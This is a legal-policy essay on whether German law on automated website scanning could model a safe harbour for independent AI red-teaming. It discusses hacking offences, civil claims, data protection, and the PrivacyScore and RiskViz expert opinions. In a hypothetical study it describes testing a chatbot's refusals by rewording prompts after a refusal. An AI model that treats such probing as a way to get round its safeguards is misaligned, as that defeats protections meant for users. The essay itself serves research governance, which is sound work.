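# German law on automated website scanning as a model for a legal safe harbour for independent AI red-teaming

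## Scanning a website, probing an AI service, and the law that applies

Security researchers often examine other people's computers. Some work under contract for the owner, but many write a program that contacts thousands of servers without asking permission and records how each one responds. German lawyers have worked out in some detail when such scanning is lawful, when it is a crime, and when it exposes the researcher to a lawsuit or a data protection case. People who test AI services from outside face similar legal uncertainty. They want to know how a chatbot behaves in public use, but the company that runs it has often forbidden the tests in its standard contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour. A legal safe harbour is a rule or binding promise that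 shields research meeting stated conditions from prosecution or lawsuits. The German work on scanning could be a model for one if the two activities are similar enough.

### What a scan sends and what a prompt sends

A browser that opens a web page sends the server a short request. The server returns the page along with technical details the visitor never sees, such as the encryption the server supports, security instructions for the browser and, often, the name of the server's software. In an automated scan, a program sends a series of such requests to many servers or websites and records their configuration or responses. *PrivacyScore* (Maass, Laubach and Herrmann, 2017) describes one such scanner and assesses its legality. The scanner checks whether a site and its mail server encrypt their traffic with sound methods, and which advertising and tracking services the page loads from elsewhere.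 Any visitor's computer receives nearly all of this information. But the encryption tests open many connections, so the program waits at least 30 minutes before scanning the same site again.

Public servers receive scans all the time. ZMap, a free tool released in 2013, made it easy to contact every address in IPv4, the older and still common internet addressing system. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that ZMap sent 35.4% of the internet-wide scan packets measured in early 2024. Most of that traffic comes from security companies and cloud providers. Universities send little of it, and none of the hundred networks that send the most belongs to a university.

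A server-side scan does more than read settings. Hantke, Roth and colleagues, in *Where Are the Red Lines?*, use the term for automated requests that check many servers for a specific behaviour, such as a known vulnerability. These requests contain something an ordinary visitor would not send, and nobody can fully predict what the server will do with it. One operator told the researchers that "you never know what kind of business workflow you're going to trigger".

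Independent probing, also called external red-teaming, is the testing of a deployed AI service by outsiders whom the provider (the company that runs the service) has neither hired nor given permission. The tester sends a prompt, a request in ordinary language, and receives an output. Guardrails are training or filters that make the service refuse or block certain requests. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a service declines to answer, an outsider can hardly tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model itself declined, or the website cut the answer off, because the tester sees only the output.

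Researchers can get access to AI models in several ways. Some developers publish their models for download, and a researcher who runs one on her own machine cannot lose access for breaking a usage policy. Some chatbots can be used without logging in. Most of the leading services require an account, either for the chat website or for the programming interface (API), through which another program can send prompts. The provider keeps a record of these exchanges. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* provide for automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to train models on conversations flagged for safety review even when the user has opted out of training. An AI provider can hold the full text of a test and link it to a paying customer, whereas a website's log usually shows a numerical address and the page requested.

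### Two projects

Suppose a German university team runs two studies. In the first, a program fetches 20,000 public websites and records their security settings. It doesn't log in or try to exploit any vulnerabilities, and it sends each site a handful of requests. In the second, the team pays for a chatbot account and uses a program to send 20,000 prompts over ten days, about 1.4 a minute, to measure how often the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. The provider's terms of service, including its usage policies, forbid automated querying and attempts to bypass safeguards.

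Both prohibitions exist in real contracts. OpenAI's European terms prohibit extracting output "automatically or programmatically" and bypassing safety mitigations. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access by bot or script unless the user has an API key or explicit permission. The team could therefore avoid the ban on automation by using the API, but it might then be measuring a different product. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health answers to different kinds of people. The chat product may draw on the user's location, earlier conversations or account history, and a test through the API can miss the effects of those signals. When they turned to the chat product itself, the terms of service, rate limits and bot detection restricted testing at scale. Using the API would also leave the ban on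 bypassing safety measures in place, since OpenAI's agreement for business customers contains it too.

It is less clear whether the medical prompts bypass anything. Asking what a frightened patient would ask looks like ordinary use. Rewording a question after a refusal, to see whether the refusal holds, is much closer to what such a clause is meant to prohibit. A serious study of dangerous advice would probably include both kinds of prompt.

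### Punishment, lawsuits, data protection and a closed account

Only the state can punish, and only under a criminal statute. The central one here is section 202a of the German Criminal Code. In the wording reproduced in *Anlage 2 Synopse* (2024), it provides for up to three years' imprisonment or a fine for anyone who, without authorisation, obtains access to data not meant for them by overcoming the data's special protection against unauthorised access (called "access security" below). Other sections cover intercepting data, altering data and disrupting computer systems. Breaking a contract is not in itself an element of section 202a, so the chatbot provider's ban on automation does not by itself make the second project a crime.

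A website operator or AI provider can bring a civil claim demanding that the researcher stop or pay damages. The claim must be based on a contract or a tort. The team has a contract with the chatbot provider but not with the 20,000 websites, which it visits without registering. If a scan crashed a website's server, the operator would rely on section 823 of the German Civil Code, which makes a person liable for negligently or intentionally violating another's rights, including property rights. A legal practitioner interviewed by Hantke and colleagues said the damages could cover specialists to repair the system, lost sales and lost customers. The researcher's good intentions would make little difference to such a claim. The chatbot provider would have trouble showing a comparable loss from 20,000 prompts sent slowly through a paid account, and seems more likely to demand that the team stop.

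Data protection law, by contrast, protects the people whom the data describe, so neither a website operator nor an AI provider can waive it on behalf of a third person whose name appears in the results. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law, a supervisory authority can order a researcher to stop processing personal data or, in many cases, impose a fine.

An AI provider can close a user's account without involving a court or public authority. OpenAI's European terms let the company suspend a user when it determines, "acting reasonably and objectively", that the user has breached them, and the user can appeal to the company. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One artist who examined how Midjourney's image generator reproduces existing works lost his account repeatedly, without warning,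 and suspensions without refunds can soon cost a researcher hundreds of dollars. Website operators can similarly block a scanner's address. "I have the right to try to not allow it," one of them wrote in the survey by Hantke and colleagues. But a block by one site removes only one entry in 20,000 from the scanning project, while a block by the chatbot provider ends the study.

This is why proposals for AI research separate the legal safe harbour from a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or block the accounts of researchers who meet stated conditions. Longpre and colleagues asked companies for both in 2024. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also asks for both, but not for blanket immunity. The usual conditions are good-faith research and coordinated disclosure. Good-faith research means testing to find and report flaws, with no more intrusion than needed and no intent to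 harm. Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agreeing with them when to publish.

A provider's promise to give up its own claims and keep a researcher's account open does not bind prosecutors. The promise may still affect whether they can bring a case under German law, because section 202a covers only unauthorised access, and access is authorised if the person entitled to the data has consented.

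### How German law deals with an undecided question

German law starts from written codes, so a lawyer with a new problem first reads the wording of the relevant section. If the wording is open to interpretation, she turns to a commentary, a reference work that collects what courts and scholars have said about each phrase of a code, section by section. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (Prior, Wais and Grabmair, 2026) gives an example from section 823, which does not settle whether a person who causes an accident has injured the "health" of someone who suffers psychological trauma from watching it. A commentary gathers the arguments on each side.

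German court rulings generally do not bind other courts in later cases, except for those of the Federal Constitutional Court. In practice, lower courts largely follow higher ones, and Chambers' *Litigation 2026* (2026) adds that a long, coherent line of decisions makes departures unlikely. Where no court has ruled, scholars' arguments may be the only guidance. When Hantke and colleagues did their interviews, there was no public German ruling on server-side scanning as of August 2023. An expert opinion on scanning therefore has more influence than a reader from a country with binding precedent might expect, though the first judge to hear a case may still reject it.

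The court hierarchy helps explain the shortage of rulings. Civil disputes worth up to €10,000 start in a local court (Amtsgericht) and larger ones in a regional court (Landgericht), according to Primerus' *Cross Border Disputes in Germany* (2026). Above them are the higher regional courts (Oberlandesgerichte) and, for questions of law only, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof). Criminal cases normally start in a local court if the expected sentence is no more than four years. The European e-Justice Portal's *National ordinary courts* implies that appeals in these cases go to the regional court and finally, on points of law, to a higher regional court. Section 202a carries a maximum sentence of three years, so a hacking case can ordinarily end without reaching the Federal Court of Justice.

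EU law takes priority over all of these where they conflict. National courts have had to apply this rule since the 1964 judgment in Costa v ENEL, although *Costa and the Primacy of Union Law* notes that the EU treaties still do not contain it. A German court that is unsure what an EU provision means can ask the Court of Justice of the European Union for a preliminary ruling (EUR-Lex, *Precedence of European law*). As a regulation, the GDPR applies directly in Germany and displaces national rules on the same matters.

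German contract law may not govern the chatbot account. OpenAI's European terms apply the law of the user's home country, but an addendum for "commercial or business use" replaces this with California law and the courts of San Francisco. It is unclear whether the addendum covers a university team, which is not an ordinary consumer but not obviously a business either.

### Whether to ask first

Asking permission would remove most of these risks, but it is unworkable for a website scan. A legal practitioner told Hantke and colleagues that consent from every operator was the only legally sound basis for a server-side scan, but that nobody could obtain it. *An Industry Perspective on Software Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports the same difficulty among companies that scan at scale. When Hantke and colleagues emailed their own survey to the standard webmaster address of 200,000 popular websites,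 159,009 messages bounced and 119 usable answers came back. They suspected that security-minded operators were the most likely to reply. A scan restricted to sites that had agreed would have the same bias and would make the web look safer than it is.

Some researchers give notice instead of obtaining consent. *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) studied how to warn operators about security problems. The research team identified its scanner in the requests it sent and through its internet address, let operators opt out, limited what it downloaded, and consulted legal experts.

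This argument from numbers does not help the chatbot project, which has only one provider to ask and could do so in one email. The case against requiring consent has to rest on independence instead. A provider that decides who may test can favour the researchers it likes, and Longpre and colleagues report that applicants to company access programmes sometimes never hear back. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* attributes the value of outside evaluation partly to its freedom from commercial and contractual ties to the developer. In health advice, for example, Gorijavolu and colleagues observe that OpenAI itself designed HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and ran it on its own models. Asking for consent could also distort the results, because a provider that knows which account belongs to the study may treat it differently, perhaps only by lifting a filter as a courtesy,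 and the team would then be testing a service that no patient uses.

Providers' most serious reason for wanting control is that an abuser can claim to be a researcher. Scanning has the same problem. The malware of two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) includes ZMap, and Durumeric and colleagues write that intent is difficult to infer from network traffic. Similarly, a question about a dangerous dose looks the same whoever types it. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from malicious users is the hard part of a technical safe harbour, but they think it can be done. Counting bad medical answers is fairly harmless, but a general rule would also have to cover people who test whether an AI service will help with weapons or fraud.

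Server load is a weaker reason in the chatbot case than in the scanning case. Website operators told Hantke and colleagues about crashes, cloud bills that rise with traffic, and outside security teams who charge for responding to alarms. A small web shop may have all of these problems. An extra 1.4 prompts a minute will not noticeably add to the load on a chatbot with millions of users, but the computing may cost more than a flat subscription covers, and flagged prompts can take up a human reviewer's time.

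The risk to users' data depends heavily on the kind of test. Many of the operators considered it unacceptable to leak or alter users' private information. A server-side scan that finds a real vulnerability can come close to doing that, while reading a site's encryption settings does not. The chatbot team would presumably invent its patients, so its prompts need not contain anyone's medical history. But language models have been known to reproduce personal details from their training data, and the team cannot be certain that none will appear in 20,000 answers.

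## Expert legal opinions on two internet scanners

Two German research groups have published the legal reasoning behind their scanners. One scanner is PrivacyScore, which checks websites and publicly ranks them against each other. Project members Max Maass and Dominik Herrmann wrote its legal analysis in 2017 with Anne Laubach, from a University of Kassel group on law and technology. The other is a search engine for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. The lawyer Arnd Böken assessed its legality in 2015 for his client, Freie Universität Berlin. Both texts therefore come from people who wanted to scan or from a lawyer they hired. Anyone can check the reasoning against the statutes, but a judge would not have to defer to it.

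### Permission to read a public website

Maass and colleagues first consider property law. Section 903 of the Civil Code lets the owner of a thing exclude everyone else from using it, but the code defines things as physical objects, so the section does not cover website data. An operator who wants to keep a scanner out therefore needs a narrower rule, which might come from copyright, data protection, competition law, criminal law or the tort that protects an established business against interference.

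Some operators claim a virtual house right, the power to turn visitors away from a website as the occupier of a building can. German courts disagree about it. Maass and colleagues cite a Hamburg regional court that recognised the right in 2008, courts in Cologne, Hamm and Ulm that made it depend on how the operator had set up the site, and rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg against it. They side with the rulings against it, arguing that the right to exclude people from a building protects possession and ownership, whereas the whole purpose of a website is for strangers to open it. Piras's book-length critique, *Virtuelles Hausrecht?*, treats the idea as an attempt to restrict internet freedom. The Hamm case, at least, had little to do with research. Schmid (2009), in *Cylaw-Report XXV*, discusses it as a case about shielding a homepage from surveillance by competitors.

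Operators may also set terms by contract. Maass and colleagues consider such terms binding only on visitors who expressly accepted them when registering. If anyone can open the page without an account, the terms are a one-sided announcement with no legal force for unregistered visitors. The same reasoning would apply to a robots.txt file, in which operators tell automated visitors which parts of a site to avoid. PrivacyScore never registers anywhere, so no contract arises.

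Copyright is more complicated. Most of the tests use only technical data that arise when a page loads, but some benefit from the page's source code. If the page were a protected work, its operator could demand that the scanning stop and claim damages. Copyright protection requires a degree of creativity that, according to Maass and colleagues, German courts have rarely found in websites. A separate right protects people who invest substantially in compiling a database, whether or not it is creative. It covers the taking of substantial parts, and a page's technical settings are hardly a substantial part. It also covers repeated and systematic taking of small parts, where the analysis is weaker. Maass and colleagues argue that PrivacyScore's use is not repeated and systematic because it stays within normal use of the data. Yet their English companion paper describes a service that rescans its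 lists regularly by default, so the argument depends entirely on whether this counts as normal use.

They also conclude that the source code is not protected as software, because HTML only describes how a page should look and gives no commands. That reasoning does not cover JavaScript, the program code that most pages send along with the HTML. Some of the same people were more careful in a later paper, *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (Maass, Pridöhl and colleagues, 2021), which warns that researchers who store a site's HTML or JavaScript might conflict with copyright law.

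The competition law and tort claims both depend on how much load a scan puts on the server. A site operator could claim unfair obstruction only if the scan disrupted the site and the scanner's operator were a competitor. A tort claim requires interference that is aimed at the business and goes beyond nuisance. Maass and colleagues answer both claims by pointing to PrivacyScore's 30-minute wait between scans of the same site, which prevents anyone from using it to overload a server with repeated scans. The wait does less about the many connections that a single encryption test opens, though according to the companion paper a scan typically generates under one megabyte of traffic.

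They deal briefly with section 202a of the Criminal Code, arguing that PrivacyScore overcomes no access security because it reads only source code that is open to everybody.

They conclude that automated scanning of this kind is permissible if no special right such as copyright protects the material and the site operator has neither made use of the data depend on prior acceptance of terms nor installed technical protective measures. Under their reasoning on competition and tort law, the scan must also not disrupt the site. The team tends to omit these conditions when it reports the result. Maass, Walter and colleagues (2018), for example, write in *On the Difficulties of Incentivizing Online Privacy through Transparency* that legal scholars found PrivacyScore "fully compliant with German law".

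The legal conclusions depend mostly on how the developers designed the scanner. Section 202a does not apply because the scanner requests public pages and breaks through no barrier. The terms of service do not apply because it never opens an account, and the pause between scans addresses the obstruction claims. If the developers changed any of these features, the corresponding part of the analysis would have to be redone.

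The hypothetical university team's website study has the same features, so almost all of the 2017 reasoning applies to it. That reasoning does not cover the chatbot study, because the team has registered and accepted the provider's terms, and the provider may well use technical measures such as rate limits or bot detection. This does not make the study unlawful, but the PrivacyScore analysis does not support it on the question of access. A chatbot that anyone can use without logging in would be a closer match, since on this view its terms would not bind a visitor who had never accepted them.

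### Publishing a bad result

PrivacyScore shows detailed findings for each site and ranks the sites. The finding that a server still offers an outdated encryption protocol is a statement of fact, which evidence can prove or disprove. Maass and colleagues regard the ranking as a value judgement built on such facts. Article 5(1) of the Basic Law, the German constitution, protects both as free expression as long as the facts are true. The project therefore archives the raw scan data, where the law allows, so that it can prove its findings.

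A website operator can object that a bad rating violates its right of personality, which in German law includes a person's reputation. A court then weighs that right against the interest in publication, and the outcome depends largely on who the operator is. Companies have only a weaker form of the right, and those that present themselves to the public have to tolerate more criticism. Public bodies generally don't have the right, and can invoke the criminal law on insult only if the statement could impair their work. Private individuals have the strongest case, and it gets stronger as more people see the criticism. Maass and colleagues suggest showing results about individuals to a limited audience. They expect the public's interest to usually outweigh that of businesses, because people can choose whether to use a site and need to know the risks of visiting it.

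Some results may also be personal data, for instance if a freelancer runs the site under her own name. She could then demand erasure under Article 17 of the GDPR. The publisher would rely on Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's interests or fundamental rights outweigh it. Maass and colleagues think that the same arguments apply to this balance and that her claim would normally fail. They apply the test only to results already stored and published, not to the collection of the data. They also rule out claims under competition law over disparaging statements if the criticism stays within the bounds of free expression.

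Maass and colleagues caution that even an accurate technical result reveals little about whether a site complies with the law. German law contained no express general duty to encrypt a website, and the GDPR requires security measures that suit the risk and take cost into account, which in some cases may mean no measures at all. A researcher can safely publish that a site lacks encryption, but would have to examine the individual case before writing that its operator is breaking the law.

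This part of the analysis applies to the chatbot study much better than the part on access does. The team can prove as a fact that the chatbot gave a particular answer to a prompt on a given day if it has saved the exchange. It should save every exchange, because the same prompt may produce a different answer a day later. A claim about how many answers were dangerous mixes fact with medical judgement, so the team would do well to publish the criteria its doctors used. On this reasoning, the provider has to tolerate a good deal of criticism because it is a company that advertises its product to millions of people. Whether its terms can restrict publication is a separate, contractual matter.

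### Missing tests, repealed statutes and wrong file numbers

The scanner in the legal analysis is less intrusive than the one the team was building. The companion paper lists checks for material that operators have left on a server by mistake, such as memory dumps and version-control directories. *PrivacyScore.org*, a slide presentation (Herrmann and Wichmann, 2017), adds database backups and private keys, and reports information leaks at about 3% of nearly 20,000 sites. A forgotten backup usually has no access protection, so section 202a may well not apply. But the site's operator never meant visitors to read it, and it may contain many customers' names, so the argument that a website exists for strangers to open is of little help here.

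The companion paper also includes a test for Heartbleed, a flaw that allowed outsiders to read parts of a server's memory, so PrivacyScore is partly a server-side scan. The 2017 analysis focuses on public source code and doesn't discuss this.

Herrmann and Wichmann put penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to test it, outside the project's scope, and the legal analysis doesn't cover it. Maass and colleagues address it in their 2021 guidance. They warn that a researcher who exploits a flaw to see whether it works may be committing a crime, and that German law forbids logging in without authorisation, even with a factory-set password. Their source for the second point is a private conversation with a public attorney who specialises in cybercrime. They also list data protection duties that the 2017 paper left out, including informing people about the processing, answering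 their requests and letting them object.

Some of the legal texts used in the 2017 paper are out of date. Parliament repealed the Telemedia Act in 2024, a new Federal Data Protection Act replaced the old one in May 2018, and the EU's draft ePrivacy Regulation never became law. These changes weaken the paper less than they might seem to, because Maass and colleagues used these texts to assess whether website operators were handling tracking and encryption lawfully. They derived the permission to scan from the Civil Code, the Criminal Code, the Copyright Act and the Act against Unfair Competition, which are all still in force, though amended in places.

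Three of the paper's case citations contain errors. It gives one Rostock decision of 27 June 2007 two file numbers, 2 E 12/07 and 2 W 12/07; the second is correct. It lists the Frankfurt judgment of 5 March 2009, a main support for the argument about terms of service, as 6 U 221/09 instead of 6 U 221/08. It also dates the Federal Court of Justice's Paperboy judgment (I ZR 259/00) to March 2003 instead of July 2003. The Hamm citation is right, as Schmid gives the same date and number. None of these errors changes the argument, but they suggest that nobody checked the footnotes very closely.

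### Over a million scans and some angry insurers

PrivacyScore operated for years on this reasoning. Herrmann (2017), in *PrivacyScore.org*, reported a single abuse complaint between June and October 2017, after the scan of a mail server. A month later Herrmann and Wichmann noted the first complaint they considered serious. By 2018 the service ran more than 60 checks and had completed over one million scans. Herrmann (2019), in *PrivacyScore.org*, reported a total of more than 1.6 million scans of nearly 120,000 websites by April 2019. He also quoted an operator who told the team to stop testing or face a criminal complaint under section 202a. Neither these accounts nor the 2021 guidance mentions a lawsuit or a prosecution.

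In a December 2017 experiment, Maass and colleagues emailed 152 German health insurers about their PrivacyScore results and told half of them where they stood in the ranking. Of the 41 insurers that replied, nine complained. Three said they were investigating whether the scan was an illegal attack, one alleged a breach of competition law and another alleged a breach of copyright.

Six of the nine complaints came from the half of the insurers that knew their rank, and five of those six mentioned the ranking. All nine came from public insurers, although the other half had more of them. The numbers are small, but publication seems to have annoyed the insurers at least as much as the scan did.

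One insurer's security officer asked the team to exclude the company's website. Almost two months later, the insurer's chief legal officer wrote that the ranking was hard to understand, that the service kept old results of excluded sites, and that this might violate the law against unfair competition. After a phone call, the team added explanations to the results pages. The insurer began to improve its website but still refused to return to the ranking.

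The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that the scans were lawful, because operators could stop the scans by asking and then had little reason to sue. Eight of the nine insurers that complained asked to be excluded. Their last results stayed online with a note about the exclusion.

### A search engine for industrial controls

*Gutachten zu dem Projekt RiskViz* (Böken, 2015) assesses a scanner with a far wider scope. The search engine goes through ranges of internet addresses and tries up to six ports (numbered entry points for particular services) on each. When a port is open, the program connects and tries to get the device to identify itself. In a short test, one processor core contacted thousands of addresses per second. At that rate, the researchers could scan one port across all of IPv4 in three and a half hours. The opinion is on the website of the university of applied sciences in Augsburg.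 According to idw, a German science news service, RiskViz was the largest joint project of a new security institute there.

Böken does not consider this a crime. No German court had ruled on port scanning under section 202a, but legal writers overwhelmingly thought it lawful because it does not bypass access security. He takes the same view of the connections that follow. In both cases, his view holds only if the scanner does not overcome any access barrier and the researchers use it to find security gaps and then warn the companies. The purpose matters because section 202c punishes people who make or obtain programs intended for hacking. He also wants the team to configure the scanner so that outsiders cannot misuse it to flood someone else's system with traffic, and he recommends getting a written undertaking from anyone who receives the software.

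The duty to warn companies differs from the approach of PrivacyScore, which published its results without asking anyone. Disclosing an exposed controller in a waterworks is different from disclosing a missing encryption setting on an insurer's homepage, because a public ranking of exposed controllers would mostly help attackers.

Böken is less sure about data protection. He argues that open ports describe the state of a machine and reveal nothing about a person, but calls the opposite view defensible. To be safe, he advises the researchers to leave out fixed internet addresses that belong to private individuals. He also thinks that changing, "dynamic" addresses are usually not personal data for an outsider, but notes that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet decided the point. The court ruled a year later, and this part of his opinion was soon dated: by 2017, two years after he wrote it,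 Maass and colleagues were citing the ruling to show that dynamic addresses can be personal data.

Böken warns most strongly about damage. Earlier research had shown that scans could make servers fail for reasons nobody fully understood, and in this project the server might be controlling machinery. The researchers had bought some Siemens controllers and found that these coped well, but they could not say how likely other devices were to react badly. German law requires anyone who creates a source of danger to take reasonable precautions. Böken takes this to mean that researchers must follow current safety standards and recommendations in their field. In one such recommendation, from 2003, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) advised testers to agree on penetration tests with the client beforehand, and it counted port scans as part of such a test. Böken tells the team to ask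 the BSI whether this advice applies to them, because in his view research that violates a recognised recommendation would be unlawful.

Böken also requires the university to assess the risk in three steps, which he takes from a Federal Constitutional Court decision about the particle collider at CERN. The university asks what harm could occur, how probable it is, and whether the risk is acceptable. The greater the possible harm, the smaller the probability that the researchers may accept. Böken allows them some risk because the constitution protects freedom of research and the public has a strong interest in safe infrastructure. The scan may go ahead if the worst possible harm is limited property damage and that damage is very unlikely. If the damage could be large or nobody can estimate it, the team must drop that part of the project and might, for example, buy the devices and test them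 in the laboratory first.

This sliding scale could be useful for a rule on AI testing, which would have to cover both weapons and medical questions. A rule that followed Böken's approach would require much stricter precautions from a team that obtained chatbot answers that would be dangerous if leaked.

Even a lawful scan may lead to an order to pay damages. Böken writes that a risk that looked negligible may look quite different after an accident, and that the case will probably depend on a technical expert's report that nobody can predict. He therefore makes insurance a precondition of the research. The university had a liability policy, but the standard terms for such policies exclude damage from the exchange of electronic data, so it had to find out whether it was covered. Researchers who are civil servants also bear full personal responsibility for the legality of what they do.

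Other teams can use Böken's arguments but cannot rely on his opinion. He wrote it solely for Freie Universität Berlin and excluded any liability to third parties. He also considered only servers in Germany under German law, which would leave much of a dispute with a foreign AI provider unresolved. The text includes a price of €11,000 plus tax for a follow-up opinion of 25 to 30 pages, which gives an idea of what a team would pay for its own advice.

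## The German hacking offences applied to scans and prompts

Böken and the PrivacyScore team both dealt with section 202a in a few lines because their scanners did not break through any barrier. The chatbot study needs a longer analysis because the team tests how firmly the chatbot refuses certain requests, which means trying to get a program to do what its owner tried to prevent. This resembles hacking, but whether it is hacking in the legal sense depends on the exact elements of the offence.

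### The elements of section 202a

A conviction under section 202a requires that the accused gained access to data without authorisation by overcoming the data's access security. The data must also not have been intended for the accused. *Die Strafbarkeit des „Hackings“* (2024), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, sets out how the commentaries read each element.

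"Data" covers only what is stored or transmitted electronically, magnetically or in some other form that people cannot perceive directly. This includes the files on a web server, an AI provider's chat records and the numbers that make up its model. The content does not have to be sensitive, because the section protects the formal interest in secrecy of whoever is entitled to control the data.

The same person decides for whom the data are intended. An outsider does not become an intended recipient just by knowing a password. But someone to whom the entitled person has given control over data does not lose that control merely by using the data for the wrong purpose or in breach of contract. A chatbot user who puts the answers into a study that the terms of service forbid is therefore still using answers that the provider sent her.

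Access security means precautions taken specifically to keep unauthorised people out or make access harder for them, such as machine locks, passwords and encryption. The protection must appear capable of working, though it need not be perfect, and must clearly show that the owner wants the data kept secret. Employees who process the data as part of their job usually face no such barrier, so they fall outside the section even when they misuse the data.

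The rule on gaining access has become stricter. When parliament introduced the offence in 1986, it deliberately left out mere intrusion and punished only people who obtained data. A reform in 2007 replaced "obtains data" with "obtains access to data". Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a white paper of the German Informatics Society, that the offence is complete once a person has created the possibility of access, even if she never looks at anything. They therefore call the section's official title, "spying on data", misleading.

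The person must also gain access by overcoming the security, which means disabling or bypassing it. Parliament wanted to exclude trivial cases, so the act must take more than negligible time or technical effort, according to the Bundestag's research service. Petersen and colleagues, however, cite a Federal Court of Justice decision (5 StR 614/19) for the view that the security has to exist but need not be objectively hard to overcome. The two statements are compatible if courts consider the kind of barrier and not the skill of the person facing it. A password would then count as access security even if an expert guessed it in seconds. In the Modern Solution case, a court in Aachen even accepted a password that anyone could find in unencrypted form.

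### Good motives, necessity and consent

HGI (2022), an IT security institute at Ruhr University Bochum, stresses that section 202a does not distinguish between a criminal and a researcher who wants to improve security. The offence does require intent, but intent is separate from motive. A researcher who opens a customer file by accident has no intent. If she thinks it quite possible that her next request will open other people's files, accepts that result and sends the request anyway, she has sufficient intent, however good her reasons are. Petersen and colleagues point out that when she later reports the flaw, she also supplies the evidence against herself.

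The legal writer Arne Klaas has argued that researchers acting on their own initiative could rely on necessity under section 34 of the Criminal Code, which justifies some acts that avert a present danger. The Bundestag's research service rejects this because a flaw that nobody has found, and that may not exist, is hardly a present danger. Finding the flaw also does not remove it, since only the operator can do that, and asking for permission would have been a milder step. The chatbot team could argue that its case involves a more immediate danger because patients receive dangerous advice every day. It would still have trouble with the other objections, because saving 20,000 answers does not in itself protect patients.

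Consent is a much safer route, since it removes the offence. A company that hires someone to look for security flaws in its systems has authorised the access, and a standing invitation can do the same for people it has never met. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which deals with American law, describes disclosure programmes through which companies authorise or invite outsiders to test a product. A German court would have little reason to treat such an invitation differently, as long as the tester kept to its limits.

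Consent has to come from someone entitled to give it. Petersen and colleagues describe products built from many manufacturers' components, where a tester would need permission from every manufacturer and some never reply. An AI provider can probably consent to tests of its own model and hidden instructions, but it is much less clear that it can consent to a stranger reading a customer's private conversations.

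### Interception, hacking tools, altered data and disruption

Section 202b punishes anyone who, without authorisation, uses technical means to obtain data not intended for them from a non-public transmission or from a computer's electromagnetic emissions. The offence applies even if the data is not secured against access. Neither of the team's projects falls under it, because a server's reply to a scanner and a chatbot's reply to a user are both intended for the recipient. The section would be relevant if the team recorded other people's traffic to the chatbot.

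Section 202c punishes the preparation of these offences with up to two years in prison. It applies to people who make, obtain or pass on passwords, or computer programs whose purpose is to commit an offence under section 202a or 202b. Security researchers feared it from the start because they often use the same tools as criminals. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court interpreted it narrowly. According to the Bundestag's research service, the decision requires that someone developed or modified the program intending to use it for such offences, and that this intention is visible from outside, for example in the program's design or advertising by its maker. It is not enough that criminals could use the program. Sebastian Golla, a criminal lawyer at Bochum, told HGI that researchers and teachers therefore have little reason to fear a conviction under section 202c, though some risk remains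 with new methods.

A web scanner or a script that sends prompts clearly has lawful uses. The part about passwords needs more care, because a test can turn up working login details. A team that deletes them and tells the owner is not preparing an offence, but a team that keeps them to see what they open could be.

Section 303a punishes anyone who unlawfully deletes, suppresses, alters or makes unusable someone else's data. Section 303b punishes anyone who seriously disrupts data processing that is of substantial importance to another person. The disruption may result from altered data, damaged equipment, or data entered or transmitted with intent to cause harm. The maximum sentence under section 303b is normally three years, five if the victim is a business or public authority, and ten in especially serious cases against such victims.

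Well-meant hacking can fall under either offence, although Petersen and colleagues exclude it because both offences involve damage or alteration. When the Federal Ministry of Justice (BMJ, 2024) explained its draft exemption for researchers, it counted both among the offences that security research can fulfil, although it considered section 202a(1) the main problem. Helpful acts can also alter data. For example, *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* (Boll, Gärtner and colleagues, 2024), a study of active cyber defence, examines the removal of malware from victims' computers under section 303a.

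### From public pages to overloaded servers

Reading public web pages, which is all the team's first project does, lies well outside these offences.

Port scans are more disputed than Böken's opinion suggests. The Bundestag's research service, relying on a commentary, says that the 2007 wording covers them. But it says this while explaining what gaining access means, and its next paragraph repeats that the access must be gained by overcoming security. A port scan finds out which entry points exist and which respond, but does not get through any of them, so Böken's view fits the wording better. A prosecutor could still cite the commentary, and the operators who might file a complaint can hardly tell a large research scan from an attack, as HGI concedes.

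A version check goes slightly further. The scanner connects to a service and records the software name and version number. The server sends these to anyone who connects, so the scanner again overcomes no access protection. Researchers then compare the version number with a list of known flaws and can tell that a server is probably vulnerable without exploiting the flaw.

Fiebig's *Lassen Sie mich durch, ich bin IT Sicherheitsforscher* describes a scan that is harder to classify. An antivirus company gave the researchers 52 public keys, a kind of digital ID, belonging to known attackers. Servers that allow remote login respond differently at the start of login if a particular key is installed on them, so the researchers could check whether attackers had secured a way back into a machine. They identified nearly 20,000 compromised systems and had the owners warned, partly through the German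 government's computer emergency team. One piece of feedback read, "if your lawyer let you do that, you need a new one".

Fiebig compares the scan to walking through a town and trying a special key in every front door. The key goes in only if burglars have tampered with the lock, and it cannot turn. Section 202a probably does not apply to the scan. Before any login, the server shows anyone who sends a correctly formed request whether a particular key is installed, and the researchers never access anything behind the login. These facts also count against the objection a lawyer might raise, that the list of keys installed on a server is itself information the operator did not mean to share.

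Changing an identifier in a web address comes closer to an offence. Many addresses contain a customer or invoice number. If a visitor changes the number and receives someone else's invoice, the data were plainly not intended for her, but it is doubtful whether they were secured against access. The Bundestag's research service excludes cases in which the attacker can break through the protection without further effort. A server that sends an invoice to anyone who enters its number arguably has no protection.

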